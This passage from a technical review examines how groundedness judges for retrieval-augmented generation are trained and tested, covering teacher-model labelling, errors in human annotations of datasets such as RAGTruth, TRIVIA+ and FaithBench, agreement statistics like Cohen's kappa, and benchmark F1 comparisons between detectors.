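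Part of that gap is a real difference in definitions, since filler such as "Here are the steps" is hardly a hallucination. But "neither" is also the label for a claim that the manual doesn't mention, such as an invented feature of the car. With these answers removed, the test measures whether GPT-4-turbo can tell supported sentences from contradicted ones, but reveals little about how it handles unsupported additions, a common kind of hallucination. A better check would have removed only the filler. Based on the two agreement figures, the exclusion affected roughly 90 answers or more, and GPT-4-turbo agreed with the annotators on fewer than 76% of them.

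The check also covers only one domain. A car manual contains short, direct instructions, while an answer about a company's accounts may require subtracting one table cell from another. Nearly half of the questions in RAGBench are about finance, but Friel and colleagues report no human check of the labels for those questions, or of the labels for contracts and medical research.

They ran a second test on mock RAG systems from ARES, an earlier evaluation framework, which mixed good and bad answers in known proportions. GPT-4-turbo's labels ranked these systems in nearly the right order, with rank correlations for groundedness between 0.78 and 1. This suggests that the labels are useful for comparing average scores, but a teacher model can rank systems correctly even if many of its individual labels are wrong.

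### Planting the errors

A developer can build examples whose labels follow from how they were made, instead of labelling existing answers. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) describes two ways to do this, both targeting claims that are hard to check because they contain several facts or because the evidence for one fact is spread over several sentences.

The first recipe starts with a claim written by a person and builds documents around it:

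1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one of the sentences left out. The corresponding fact should then lack support, and so should the claim.

Suppose one fact is that return postage is free within the UK. The two sentences might be "The shop pays the postage on parcels that carry its label" and "Every customer in the UK receives one of these labels." Without the second sentence, a reader can't tell whether UK customers pay.

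The missing sentence may be redundant, so GPT-4 checks whether the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts together still support the fact. If they do, the document is discarded. GPT-4 is more reliable on this short input than on a whole document. The student model is then trained to judge the full claim against the full document, which is harder than the check GPT-4 performed.

The recipe also combines the facts into smaller claims. A claim with two facts yields three versions, one for each fact and one for both. Pairing these with the complete document and up to four incomplete ones gives up to 15 labelled pairs, 7 supported and 8 unsupported. The same claim can have different labels depending on one sentence in the document, so the student can't rely on the claim's wording.

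The second recipe starts with a real document, which makes the text more natural. GPT-4 summarises each third of the document in one sentence. The recipe then removes sentences one at a time from that third, or replaces it with another third, and an entailment check determines which facts in the summary are still supported. These labels depend more on the model's judgement than those in the first recipe.

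Together the recipes produced 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an entailment dataset in which people wrote examples to try to fool existing models, and trained a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model. Its average balanced accuracy on ten human-labelled datasets was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with Flan-T5 and $107 with GPT-4.

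The same Flan-T5 reached only 61.4% when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. In a cleaner comparison, the only change was to add the 14,000 synthetic examples to the training of AlignScore, which had already been trained on 4.7 million others. Its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

The student also seems to have learned to check several facts together, since its accuracy fell by 1.4 points when Tang and colleagues split the test claims into single facts. But the test datasets rarely require evidence from distant passages or separate documents, so the results don't establish that the method works for RAG answers that need such evidence.

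### Labelling the errors that models make

Planted errors may not resemble the errors of real systems, so Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) collected naturally occurring errors in *TrueTeacher*. They trained five T5 models of very different sizes to summarise news and ran them all on the same articles. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not.

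The summaries contained plenty of errors because weak models wrote some of them and strong models wrote others. FLAN-PaLM marked 68% of the smallest model's summaries as inconsistent, but only 14% of the largest model's. The final dataset had 1.4 million labelled summaries.

For comparison, they tested several methods that plant errors by editing summaries written by people. One, Falsesum, removes phrases and fills the gaps with other phrases from the article or with invented text. The table shows the AUROC of an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI alone or with 100,000 examples from either method. All the examples use CNN and Daily Mail articles.

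| Training data | Tests on CNN and Daily Mail articles | Tests on articles from XSum, another news dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI only | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| ANLI and Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| ANLI and TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

The two methods work equally well on familiar articles. On unfamiliar ones, the student trained with Falsesum did worse than one trained without synthetic data, apparently because it had learned to recognise Falsesum's edits, which don't occur in real summaries. The comparison somewhat favours TrueTeacher, because the models that wrote its summaries had been trained to summarise on XSum. Its students were therefore trained on summaries in XSum's style, even though the articles were new.

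Editing can also produce wrong labels. In one example, an article describes a fire engine that sank into a "water-logged sinkhole" in Los Angeles. Falsesum edited a summary so that water, instead of a sinkhole, nearly swallowed the engine, and labelled the edited summary false. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the article supports the edited summary.

FLAN-PaLM's labels contain errors too. Ten researchers checked 100 of them, 50 marking a summary as consistent and 50 as inconsistent. They found that 49 of the inconsistent labels were correct but only 40 of the consistent ones, so most of the teacher model's mistakes were missed inconsistencies.

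The paper reports an overall accuracy of 89%, measured on a sample with equal numbers of each label. In the full dataset, 66% of the labels are "consistent", and these are less reliable. Weighting the results to match the full dataset gives an accuracy of about 86% and suggests that FLAN-PaLM missed more than a quarter of the inconsistent summaries. Both figures are rough because they are based on only 50 checks per label.

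An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on the full TrueTeacher dataset and ANLI scored higher than its teacher, FLAN-PaLM. Its average AUROC on five human-labelled sets was 0.878, compared with 0.849 for FLAN-PaLM and 0.827 for the same T5 trained on ANLI alone. ANLI contributed human labels, so the result isn't due to the teacher's labels alone. With 100,000 TrueTeacher examples and no ANLI, the student scored 0.852, about the same as its teacher.

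### Mixed sources and majority votes

Galileo combined several of these methods for Luna-2. According to Goel and colleagues, its customers donated anonymised production data, and human annotators labelled it. Where such data was scarce, large language models generated more, inserted hallucinations into faithful answers, and rewrote public datasets to fit Galileo's definitions. Where human annotation wasn't practical, several large models from different providers voted on the label.

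Training the groundedness judge took about 100,000 examples. Goel and colleagues don't give the proportion from each source or measure how often the votes match human labels, so the contribution of each source and of the voting is unknown.

How much a vote helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. If half of each model's errors fall on the same 5% of answers and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, because voting can't correct the shared errors. If all their errors coincide, voting doesn't improve accuracy. Using models from different providers is therefore sensible, but they are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes on, say, footnotes in a financial table.

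### What a student inherits

How often a student agrees with people depends on how often it disagrees with its teacher and on which answers. For example, a teacher might agree with people on 93% of answers, as GPT-4-turbo did on the filtered DelucionQA set, and a student might agree with that teacher on a hypothetical 90%.

Out of 1,000 answers, the teacher is wrong on 70 and the student departs from it on 100. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a student that departs from a wrong label must be right. If x is the share of answers on which the teacher is wrong and the student departs from it, the student's agreement with people is

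1 − 0.10 − 0.07 + 2x = 0.83 + 2x

The value of x can't be below 0 or above 0.07, so the agreement lies between 83% and 97%.

| The student's 100 departures from its teacher | Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fall on right labels | 0 | 100 | 83.0% |
| Are unrelated to the teacher's errors | 7 | 93 | 84.4% |
| Fall equally on right and wrong labels | 50 | 50 | 93.0% |
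| Include all of the teacher's errors | 70 | 30 | 97.0% |

The student is more accurate than its teacher only if it is right in more than half of the cases where they disagree. This is hard to achieve when the teacher is wrong on just 7% of answers. If the two models' errors are independent, the student's accuracy is about nine points below its teacher's.

A weaker teacher lowers the whole range. If the teacher agrees with people 76% of the time, as on the unfiltered DelucionQA answers, the student would agree with people between 66% and 86% of the time, and about 71% of the time if the errors were independent.

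A test that uses the teacher's labels as the truth can't distinguish these cases. All four students in the table would score 90%, and each correction of the teacher's errors would count as a mistake. Belyi and colleagues' main test across industries has this problem, since GPT-4-turbo supplied the labels and gets a perfect score by definition. They also tested Luna on RAGTruth's human labels, which is stronger evidence. Goel and colleagues describe their test sets as human-annotated, but their groundedness test is RAGBench, so Luna-2's F1 of 0.95 there measures agreement with GPT-4-turbo.

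### Why random errors do less harm than systematic ones

Belyi and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4-turbo's labels are noisy, but they expect the large number of labels to help Luna more than the errors hurt it. That depends on the kind of errors GPT-4-turbo makes.

Suppose a teacher reverses 10% of its labels at random. Among 100 similar sentences that are all supported, it marks about 90 as supported and 10 as unsupported. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, and the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probability equals the average label. The student therefore gives all 100 sentences a score near 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks them all as supported and so makes fewer errors than its teacher.

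More generally, let p be the true probability that an answer of a certain kind is grounded and r the share of labels that the teacher reverses. The share of such answers labelled as grounded is

p′ = (1 − r)p + r(1 − p) = r + (1 − 2r)p

As long as r is below one half, p′ rises with p, and a p of 0.5 stays at 0.5. With enough data, the student therefore ranks answers correctly and gives the same verdicts as one trained on perfect labels. But its probabilities move towards 0.5, so with r = 0.1, a true 0.8 becomes 0.74. In practice, the student also needs more examples than it would with perfect labels, and a large model trained for too long may memorise the wrong labels instead of averaging them out.

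Systematic errors don't average out. If the teacher always treats correct sums as unsupported, every correct sum in the training data has the wrong label, and more data only reinforces the mistake. The student can even do worse than its teacher. If the teacher wrongly flags 60% of one kind of sentence, and the student can't tell which ones, it learns a support probability of 0.4 and flags all of them. Averaging therefore helps only with the kinds of sentence that the teacher usually labels correctly.

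Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of label errors. They randomly reversed some of FLAN-PaLM's labels until their expected accuracy roughly matched that of Falsesum's labels. In another run, they replaced Falsesum's labels with FLAN-PaLM's. The table gives the average AUROC for two sizes of student model.

| Summaries | Labels | Large student (T5-11B) | Small student (T5-base) |
|---|---|---|---|
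| Written by models | FLAN-PaLM | 0.864 | 0.819 |
| Written by models | FLAN-PaLM, some reversed at random | 0.855 | 0.791 |
| Edited by Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 0.853 | 0.789 |
| Edited by Falsesum | Falsesum | 0.808 | 0.735 |

Random errors lowered the large student's AUROC by 0.009 and the small student's by 0.028. Falsesum's labels, which have about the same expected accuracy as the randomly corrupted ones, lowered it by 0.045 and 0.054 compared with FLAN-PaLM's labels on the same summaries. Systematic errors could explain the larger drops, since Falsesum labels every edit as false, including harmless ones. But the two comparisons use different summaries, so the kind of error may not explain the whole difference. Even the cleanest labels came from a model, so the experiment has no error-free baseline.

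In a related experiment, Gekhman and colleagues asked FLAN-PaLM to verify its own labels and filtered the dataset accordingly. The remaining labels were more accurate, but the student didn't improve. It may already have averaged out the errors that the filter removed.

FLAN-PaLM's tendency to miss inconsistencies is compatible with its student's success. Suppose the teacher misses 28% of inconsistent summaries, roughly the rate implied by the human check, and misses them at random. The student's scores would then all rise without changing order, so its AUROC would stay the same. But a summary with a 31% chance of being consistent would score 0.5, so the student would be too lenient at the usual threshold, and an operator would need some human labels to set a better one.

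### A teacher that flags too much

Other teacher models err in the opposite direction. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) needed labels for a monitor that detects hallucinations from the answering model's internal attention patterns. RAGTruth had human labels for only three of their six models, so for the other three they generated new answers and had Qwen2.5-32B mark the unsupported passages. They then audited 90 of these answers, ten for each combination of model and task.

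| Task | Answers with at least one flag | Flagged passages |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | 13 of 30 | 35 |
| Answering questions | 28 of 30 | 76 |
| Describing structured data | 30 of 30 | 109 |

Many of the flags were right. One correctly flagged summary called the musician B.B. King a 15-time Grammy winner, while the article mentioned only his 30 nominations. Clear misses were rare. The main problem was false alarms, concentrated in question answering and in descriptions of structured data. Qwen flagged cheese and cooking spray in an answer about a recipe that lists both, and free Wi-Fi and outdoor seating for a restaurant whose record includes them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't give an overall rate of false alarms.

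Some errors came from the order of the output. Qwen listed the passages it flagged before explaining them, and it sometimes withdrew a flag in the explanation. In one case it flagged the sentence "The magazine issued an apology" and then noted that the article supported it. The software read only the list, so the wrong label stayed. This affected about 1.7% of flags. The RAGBench prompt avoids the problem because it requires the explanation first.

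Bar-Shalom and colleagues consider the labels good enough for training, partly because the false alarms usually cover whole clauses and don't spread beyond them. That limits the number of wrong tokens, but the errors still tend to fall on faithful restatements in long, itemised answers, a pattern that a student model could easily learn. If Qwen flags most restatements of this kind, its student may flag nearly all of them.

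The tests on those three models also use Qwen's labels as the reference, so a monitor that learned to flag the cheese would score higher on that example than one that correctly passed it.

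## How reliable are the human grades that judges are compared with?

Testing a judge on human labels avoids comparing it with the model that taught it. But people also overlook sentences and disagree about what counts as support, and their mistakes distort the judge's measured accuracy. If a judge flags a real error that the annotators missed, the flag is counted as a false alarm.

### How people annotated RAGTruth

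Many of the judges described so far were trained or tested on RAGTruth. Niu and colleagues built it from 2,965 inputs across three tasks: answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and describing restaurants and nightlife venues from a structured listing and up to three customer reviews. Six models (two from OpenAI, three sizes of Llama 2 and one from Mistral) responded to every input, giving 17,790 answers.

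The annotators came from a professional vendor, had degrees in English, communications or related fields, and earned $25 an hour. Each task page showed them the context and all six answers. They marked every unsupported span and labeled it as one of four types.

| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evident conflict | A plain contradiction of the context, such as a wrong number or a misspelled name |
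| Subtle conflict | A change of wording that alters the meaning, such as a term that implies a different severity |
| Evident baseless information | Invented details with no support in the context |
| Subtle baseless information | Inferred details, opinions or feelings that go beyond the context |

Even an evident conflict can be easy to miss. In one example, a passage says that 3D ultrasounds are best performed between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The answer recommends 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", which attaches a range from the passage to the wrong claim.

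Two people annotated each answer independently, and answers with considerably different annotations received a third review. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, because both annotators can overlook the same error. They also include some agreement that would occur by chance.

### Cohen's kappa and the problem with averages

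Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If p_o is the share of items on which two graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The calculation of p_e assumes that each grader uses each label as often as before but assigns the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

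RAGTruth's final labels mark 43.1% of answers as hallucinated. If each annotator flagged answers at that rate, they would agree by chance on 0.431² + 0.569², or 51%, of them. The reported agreement of 91.8% would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.83, which is still high. The correction matters more when hallucinations are rare. If two graders each flag 5 of 100 answers and only 2 of their flagged answers match, they agree on 94% of the answers, but their kappa is 0.37.

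Kappa can also show disagreement on individual answers when the average scores are nearly the same. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested JAMN Bot, a chatbot that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored the groundedness of 39 answers on a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.632 for the people and 1.667 for GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 matched the people's median score on only 28 answers, and the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two scores are one point apart, was 0.40.

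The averages were so close because the differences nearly cancelled out. The judge awarded 65 points in total and the human graders about 64, even though they disagreed on 11 answers. In a more extreme case, two graders could each give 2 points to eight of ten answers and 0 to the other two, but choose different answers for the zeros. Both averages would be 1.6, but the graders would agree on only six answers, fewer than the 6.8 expected by chance, so kappa would be −0.25.

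Inconsistent human scoring doesn't explain the low kappa for JAMN Bot. The three raters gave identical scores to 90% of the answers, and their pairwise kappa averaged 0.87. The task was relatively easy for them, since the bot's whole knowledge base was ten short chunks of text. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.89 among the raters for these answers but 0.66 for answers from a full-precision version of the same language model. With only 39 answers, all these figures are uncertain.

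### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Two later projects re-examined RAGTruth's test set and found many unmarked errors. Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) covers 408 question-answering and summarisation examples. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that two annotators independently reviewed these examples and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

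The tenfold increase may not be typical of the whole dataset. The original labels included about one span for every five of these answers, roughly half the rate for the same two tasks across RAGTruth, which left more room for additions. The count can also rise when annotators mark one long error as several short spans.

Yu and colleagues made a broader revision, RAGTruth-Enhance, which covers 2,675 answers from all three tasks. They used a language model, which they don't name, to compare each answer with its context and flag those where its verdict differed from the original annotation. It flagged 1,546 answers (58%). Two of the paper's authors then independently reviewed only the flagged answers, settled their differences by discussion, and decided which labels to change.

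In 676 of the 1,546 cases, the original annotators had marked no error at all. Yu and colleagues report that the revised labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original ones. Together, the two figures imply that the share of answers with a marked hallucination rose from about 37% to 62%. The revision added 3,540 spans, which the researchers sorted into these categories:

| Category | Added spans | Share | Example |
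|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.6% | The source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter another, and the answer calls it a "common route" |
| Numeric or logical inconsistency | 900 | 25.4% | The source has 95 passengers and 5 crew falling ill, and the answer has "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.5% | The source discusses whether a group could sue for defamation, and the answer presents a tentative legal argument as settled |
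| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.1% | The source names a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", and the answer changes this to the more familiar "John Doe" |
| Other | 366 | 10.3% | |

The passengers and the plaintiff's name are mistakes that a careful second reader should catch. Generalisations and inferences make up 56% of the added spans, and some of those probably depend on how strictly the reader interprets the source. The revision therefore both corrects mistakes and applies a stricter standard, and the published categories don't separate the two.

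The revised labels also warrant caution. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 both as the number of cases the model flagged and as the number in which the new labels differ from the old. If both counts are right, the reviewers never kept an original label that the model had flagged. The model may have been right every time, but the reviewers may instead have deferred to its flags, or the paper may use one of the numbers loosely. The same researchers built a hallucination detector and tested it on these labels, so independent reviewers would have been preferable.

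The reviewers didn't systematically examine the other 1,129 answers, on which the model agreed with the original annotation. Yu and colleagues checked 70 of them and report an accuracy above 98%, which means at most one mistake. With a sample that small, the true error rate could still be several percent. Errors that both the original annotators and the model missed will mostly remain, and those may also be the hardest for other language models to detect.

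### Annotating long contexts

RAGTruth's contexts average 381 words, so an annotator can read the whole context before judging an answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues at Amazon annotated answers with much longer contexts. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers, of which 1,123 (35%) are hallucinated. Its contexts average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 for RAGTruth's question-answering task, and the longest has 94,000.

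The questions and contexts come from five existing datasets, including Wikipedia articles, web searches and medical papers. To find more hallucinations for the same annotation budget, Chen and colleagues chose questions where a commercial model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. They then had two other models answer the same questions. This selection doesn't alter any answer, but it means the 35% hallucination rate is not a natural one.

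Eighteen annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. "Supported" means the article backs the sentence, and "Contradicted" means the article conflicts with it. "Not Mentioned" covers claims that the article neither confirms nor refutes. "Supplementary" is for text that makes no claim relevant to the question, such as "The answer is based on my understanding of the article". Sentences labeled "Supported" or "Supplementary" count as faithful.

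After two rounds of training with feedback from the researchers, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. If there were only two labels and the annotators erred independently, that second figure would be 92%, since 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92. With four labels it should be even higher, because two annotators who are both wrong can choose different wrong labels. The annotators therefore seem to have made some of the same mistakes, which extra votes can't correct.

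Chen and colleagues still relied on votes to improve the labels. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and if fewer than three of the four agreed, another two voted. The researchers then removed several weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from their pattern of agreement with the others. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each sentence in the rest of the data.

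A majority vote set each sentence's label, and the strictest of those labels became the label for the whole answer. In the paper's example, an answer gets the date and importance of the Battle of Gettysburg right, but the entire answer counts as unfaithful because one sentence adds "over 50,000 casualties", a number that isn't in the context.

This rule is sensitive to annotation errors. If each voter were right 77% of the time, independently, a majority of three would be right 87% of the time. An answer with three supported sentences would then get three correct labels only 65% of the time, and many of the mistakes would cause the whole answer to be labeled unfaithful. Removing weak annotators should have made the labels more accurate than this, but Chen and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the final labels. Where three people voted, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than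 two graders, was 0.46, well below the 0.83 estimated for RAGTruth, although different label schemes make the figures hard to compare.

### Deliberately noisy labels and criteria for a benchmark

TRIVIA+ also comes with sets of deliberately worse labels, so that researchers can study what such errors do to judges. Chen and colleagues made them in four ways:

- A commercial language model labels the answers. Its verdicts match the final human labels 74.9% of the time.
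- One annotator's labels replace the final ones wherever the two differ, as if that person had worked unchecked. The researchers add further annotators until 15% of the labels are wrong.
- Minority votes from any annotator replace 15% of the final labels, which imitates poor quality control.
- Random reversals change 15% of the labels.

In the abstract of the published version, Chen and colleagues count three sets and leave out the random reversals. The errors in those three sets depend on the answer and tend to affect difficult cases, as real annotation errors do.

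Such errors can make a test misleading as well as less precise. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three examples in its prompt, had an F1 of 0.69 on the clean test labels and 0.93 on the labels from the language model. Those labels apparently came from the same judge without the examples, so the higher score mostly reflects the similarity between two versions of one judge. Reversing labels at random lowered the F1 to 0.61 and using minority votes lowered it to 0.64, while labels from unchecked annotators barely changed it (0.68). Chen and colleagues suggest that human errors fall on borderline answers, where the judge is often wrong as well, so their effects on the score partly cancel.

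The dataset was built to meet seven criteria for a good hallucination benchmark. The hallucinations should occur naturally, because planted errors are easier to detect. People should verify the test labels, and the training labels should contain realistic errors. The contexts should be long. The benchmark should include both contradictions and unsupported additions, and cover several language models and domains.

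Of the 24 datasets in their comparison, only TRIVIA+ meets all seven criteria, which is unsurprising because its creators chose them. RAGTruth meets all but the one for noisy training labels. The criterion on human verification requires researchers to disclose how much their annotators disagreed but sets no minimum for accuracy. RAGTruth meets it even though Yu and colleagues later found unmarked errors in hundreds of its answers.

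### People and GPT-4o at TREC 2024

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a larger comparison of human and model grades at its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared trained NIST assessors with GPT-4o on answers from 45 entries to TREC's RAG competition. The questions came from Bing searches and called for long answers. Each answer sentence cited web passages, and both the assessor and GPT-4o judged whether the first cited passage supported the sentence fully, partly or not at all.

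The assessors worked from scratch on 22 questions and saw GPT-4o's label before giving their own on another 14. Thakur and colleagues then had someone who had not made the original assessments judge a random sample of 537 disagreements from scratch. The kappas in the table follow from the published agreement rates and label counts.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4o's label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences judged | 6,742 | 4,165 |
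| Exact agreement between assessor and GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Sampled disagreements where the independent person chose GPT-4o's label | 51% | 52% |
| Sampled disagreements where the independent person chose the assessor's label | 31% | 37% |
| Sampled disagreements where the independent person chose neither label | 18% | 11% |

Assessors who saw GPT-4o's label may have accepted it unless it was clearly wrong, and the questions were also different, so the higher agreement in the right-hand column doesn't show that seeing the label made people more accurate. When assessors worked without the label, they found no support for 35% of sentences, while GPT-4o found none for 18% and chose partial support more often. As with JAMN Bot, disagreement on single answers had little effect on the averages. When Thakur and colleagues ranked the 45 entries by average support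 score, the human and GPT-4o rankings were similar, with a Kendall correlation above 0.79.

When GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o more often. This is limited evidence that GPT-4o was right, because it depends on one person whose grading habits differed from both. The independent person found full support for half of the disputed sentences, while the assessors had found no support for 47% of them and GPT-4o had chosen partial support for about half. Llama 3.1 405B also agreed more often with GPT-4o, but it used the same prompt and may share the same tendencies.

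Some human errors were clearly careless. One answer said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The passage gave both ages, but the assessor marked the sentence as unsupported. Assessors tended to miss evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage. They sometimes marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, perhaps because they already knew the claim was true. GPT-4o made other mistakes, such as treating police and security specialists as the same or ignoring the end of a sentence.

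Other cases are less clear. One answer said that "some partners" had reportedly taken advantage of Swift's inexperience, but the passage reported this about only one. Thakur and colleagues count the assessor's "full support" as correct and GPT-4o's "partial support" as a mistake. A strict reader could reasonably agree with GPT-4o's label, since a statement about one partner doesn't establish a claim about several.

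### Careless errors and real ambiguity

Pointing out the evidence corrects a careless error, but people can still disagree about an ambiguous case. The annotation process in *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate the two. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the 750 summaries in Vectara's benchmark. At least two annotators marked each summary independently, then discussed their disagreements in a second round. They could keep their original labels if they were still confident in them.

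In the first round, agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was as low as 0 in some cases. After discussion, it was 0.749 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly wrong. The annotators did not have to change their grades, so much of the initial disagreement probably came from oversights. These summaries were unusually hard, chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary answers should be higher.

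FaithBench makes the remaining disagreement easier to study by separating benign additions, which are supported by general knowledge or common sense, from unwanted hallucinations, which contradict the source or lack such support. Its "questionable" label covers cases where people disagree about whether there is a hallucination at all.

| Label | Source | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Questionable | The train was 2 hours 45 minutes late | The train was almost 3 hours late |
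| Benign | President Biden visited Japan today | Joe Biden was in Japan today |
| Benign | A university has students from 90 nations, and 23% of its students are minorities | The university has a diverse student body |
| Unwanted | The Earth was believed flat | The Earth was flat |

Adding the benign label as a third category lowered alpha to 0.679. When benign summaries counted as consistent and questionable ones formed the third category, alpha fell to 0.582. Even specialists who had discussed their disagreements found it hard to agree on borderline cases. Collecting more votes on such a case would produce a majority, but it would only reflect which convention most annotators preferred.

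Datasets differ on which inferences and outside knowledge an answer may include. TRIVIA+'s guidelines allow direct inferences, so if the context says a company will "pick, pack, ship" products, an answer may say that it handles fulfilment logistics. RAGTruth is stricter about inferences, such as an answer's description of onions as cooked. TRIVIA+ also lets annotators look up general concepts, but not facts about particular people. If an article mentions only "Docter", the answer can't call him Pete Docter, Pixar's chief creative officer. Under FaithBench's scheme, the added first name would probably count as benign, as Joe Biden's does. The instructions given to GPT-4-turbo for labelling RAGBench accept some well-known facts outright. A judge trained under one of these conventions will appear to make mistakes under another, even if it reads every document correctly.

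The choice can also change which language model appears most faithful. The following table gives the share of each model's FaithBench summaries that count as hallucinated under three definitions.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
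| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 66.7% | 77.3% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from joint third to seventh of the ten models when benign hallucinations are counted, because it often added background that readers might welcome. Whether GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-Turbo ranks first also depends on whether they are counted.

Bao and colleagues count questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as acceptable in their own test of detectors. Under the strict definition of groundedness, however, a benign addition is a definite failure, while a questionable one may be a fair paraphrase. A judge that correctly applied the strict definition would therefore lose points in this test for flagging the addition of Joe Biden's first name.

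## How accurate are learned judges beside entailment models and prompted LLMs?

Developers of groundedness judges often report a score on RAGTruth because it is public and has human-labelled answers. Kovács and Recski collected response-level results for several judges from 2024 and added their own from 2025. The table gives F1 in percent, with hallucinated answers as the positive class. The first two rows are simple baseline rules that ignore what the answer says.

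| Judge or rule | Trained on RAGTruth? | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | – | 30.2 | 78.3 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| Flag only data-to-text answers | – | 0 | 78.3 | 0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | No | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Luna | No | 51.3 | 75.9 | 52.5 | 65.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Yes | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect-large | Yes | 70.2 | 88.5 | 59.7 | 79.2 |
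| RAG-HAT | Yes | 74.8 | 91.6 | 67.6 | 83.9 |

The rules score this well because hallucinations are spread so unevenly across tasks. RAGTruth's test set has 900 answers for each task. The published recall figures imply that 579 of the data-to-text answers, which describe restaurants, contain a hallucination, compared with 204 of the summaries and 160 of the answers to questions. Flagging every data-to-text answer and passing everything else therefore scores almost as well as GPT-4-turbo and less than three points below Luna. On data-to-text, GPT-4-turbo's recall was 100% and its precision was 64.3%, the same as the share of those answers that are hallucinated, so it must have flagged all or nearly all of them.

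The three best judges were trained on RAGTruth's own training set, which shares its tasks, six answering models and annotators' habits with the test set. RAG-HAT is a Llama-3-8B model that gives a verdict and describes each hallucination. Its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Most of its lead over LettuceDetect comes from fewer false alarms (87.3% precision against 80.4%).

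LettuceDetect's F1 falls from 88.5% on data-to-text answers to 59.7% on summaries, partly because a smaller share of the summaries are hallucinated. If summaries were hallucinated as often as data-to-text answers, and LettuceDetect kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on them, its F1 would be about 69%. The other 19 points of the drop are because hallucinations in summaries are harder to detect, since LettuceDetect finds 87% of the hallucinated data-to-text answers but only 56% of the hallucinated summaries.

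Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one detector is better than another. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a Llama-2-13B detector on RAGTruth five times, changing only the random seed. Four runs scored between 77.5% and 79.6%, and the fifth failed, scoring 41.4%. The average gap of 3.9 points between this detector and a 7-billion-parameter one was not statistically reliable. The half-point gap between the fine-tuned Llama and LettuceDetect is much smaller than the 2.1-point spread among the four successful runs, but RAG-HAT's lead of almost five points is probably real.

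Pooling the tasks inflates AUROC too. A detector that ranked answers by task alone, with data-to-text as most suspect and question answering as least, would have an AUROC of 0.73 on the pooled test set. *RAGScope* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, on all of RAGTruth, but only 0.69 to 0.74 within each task. A score for each task is therefore more informative than a single overall score.

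### Judges of 2026 on the same test

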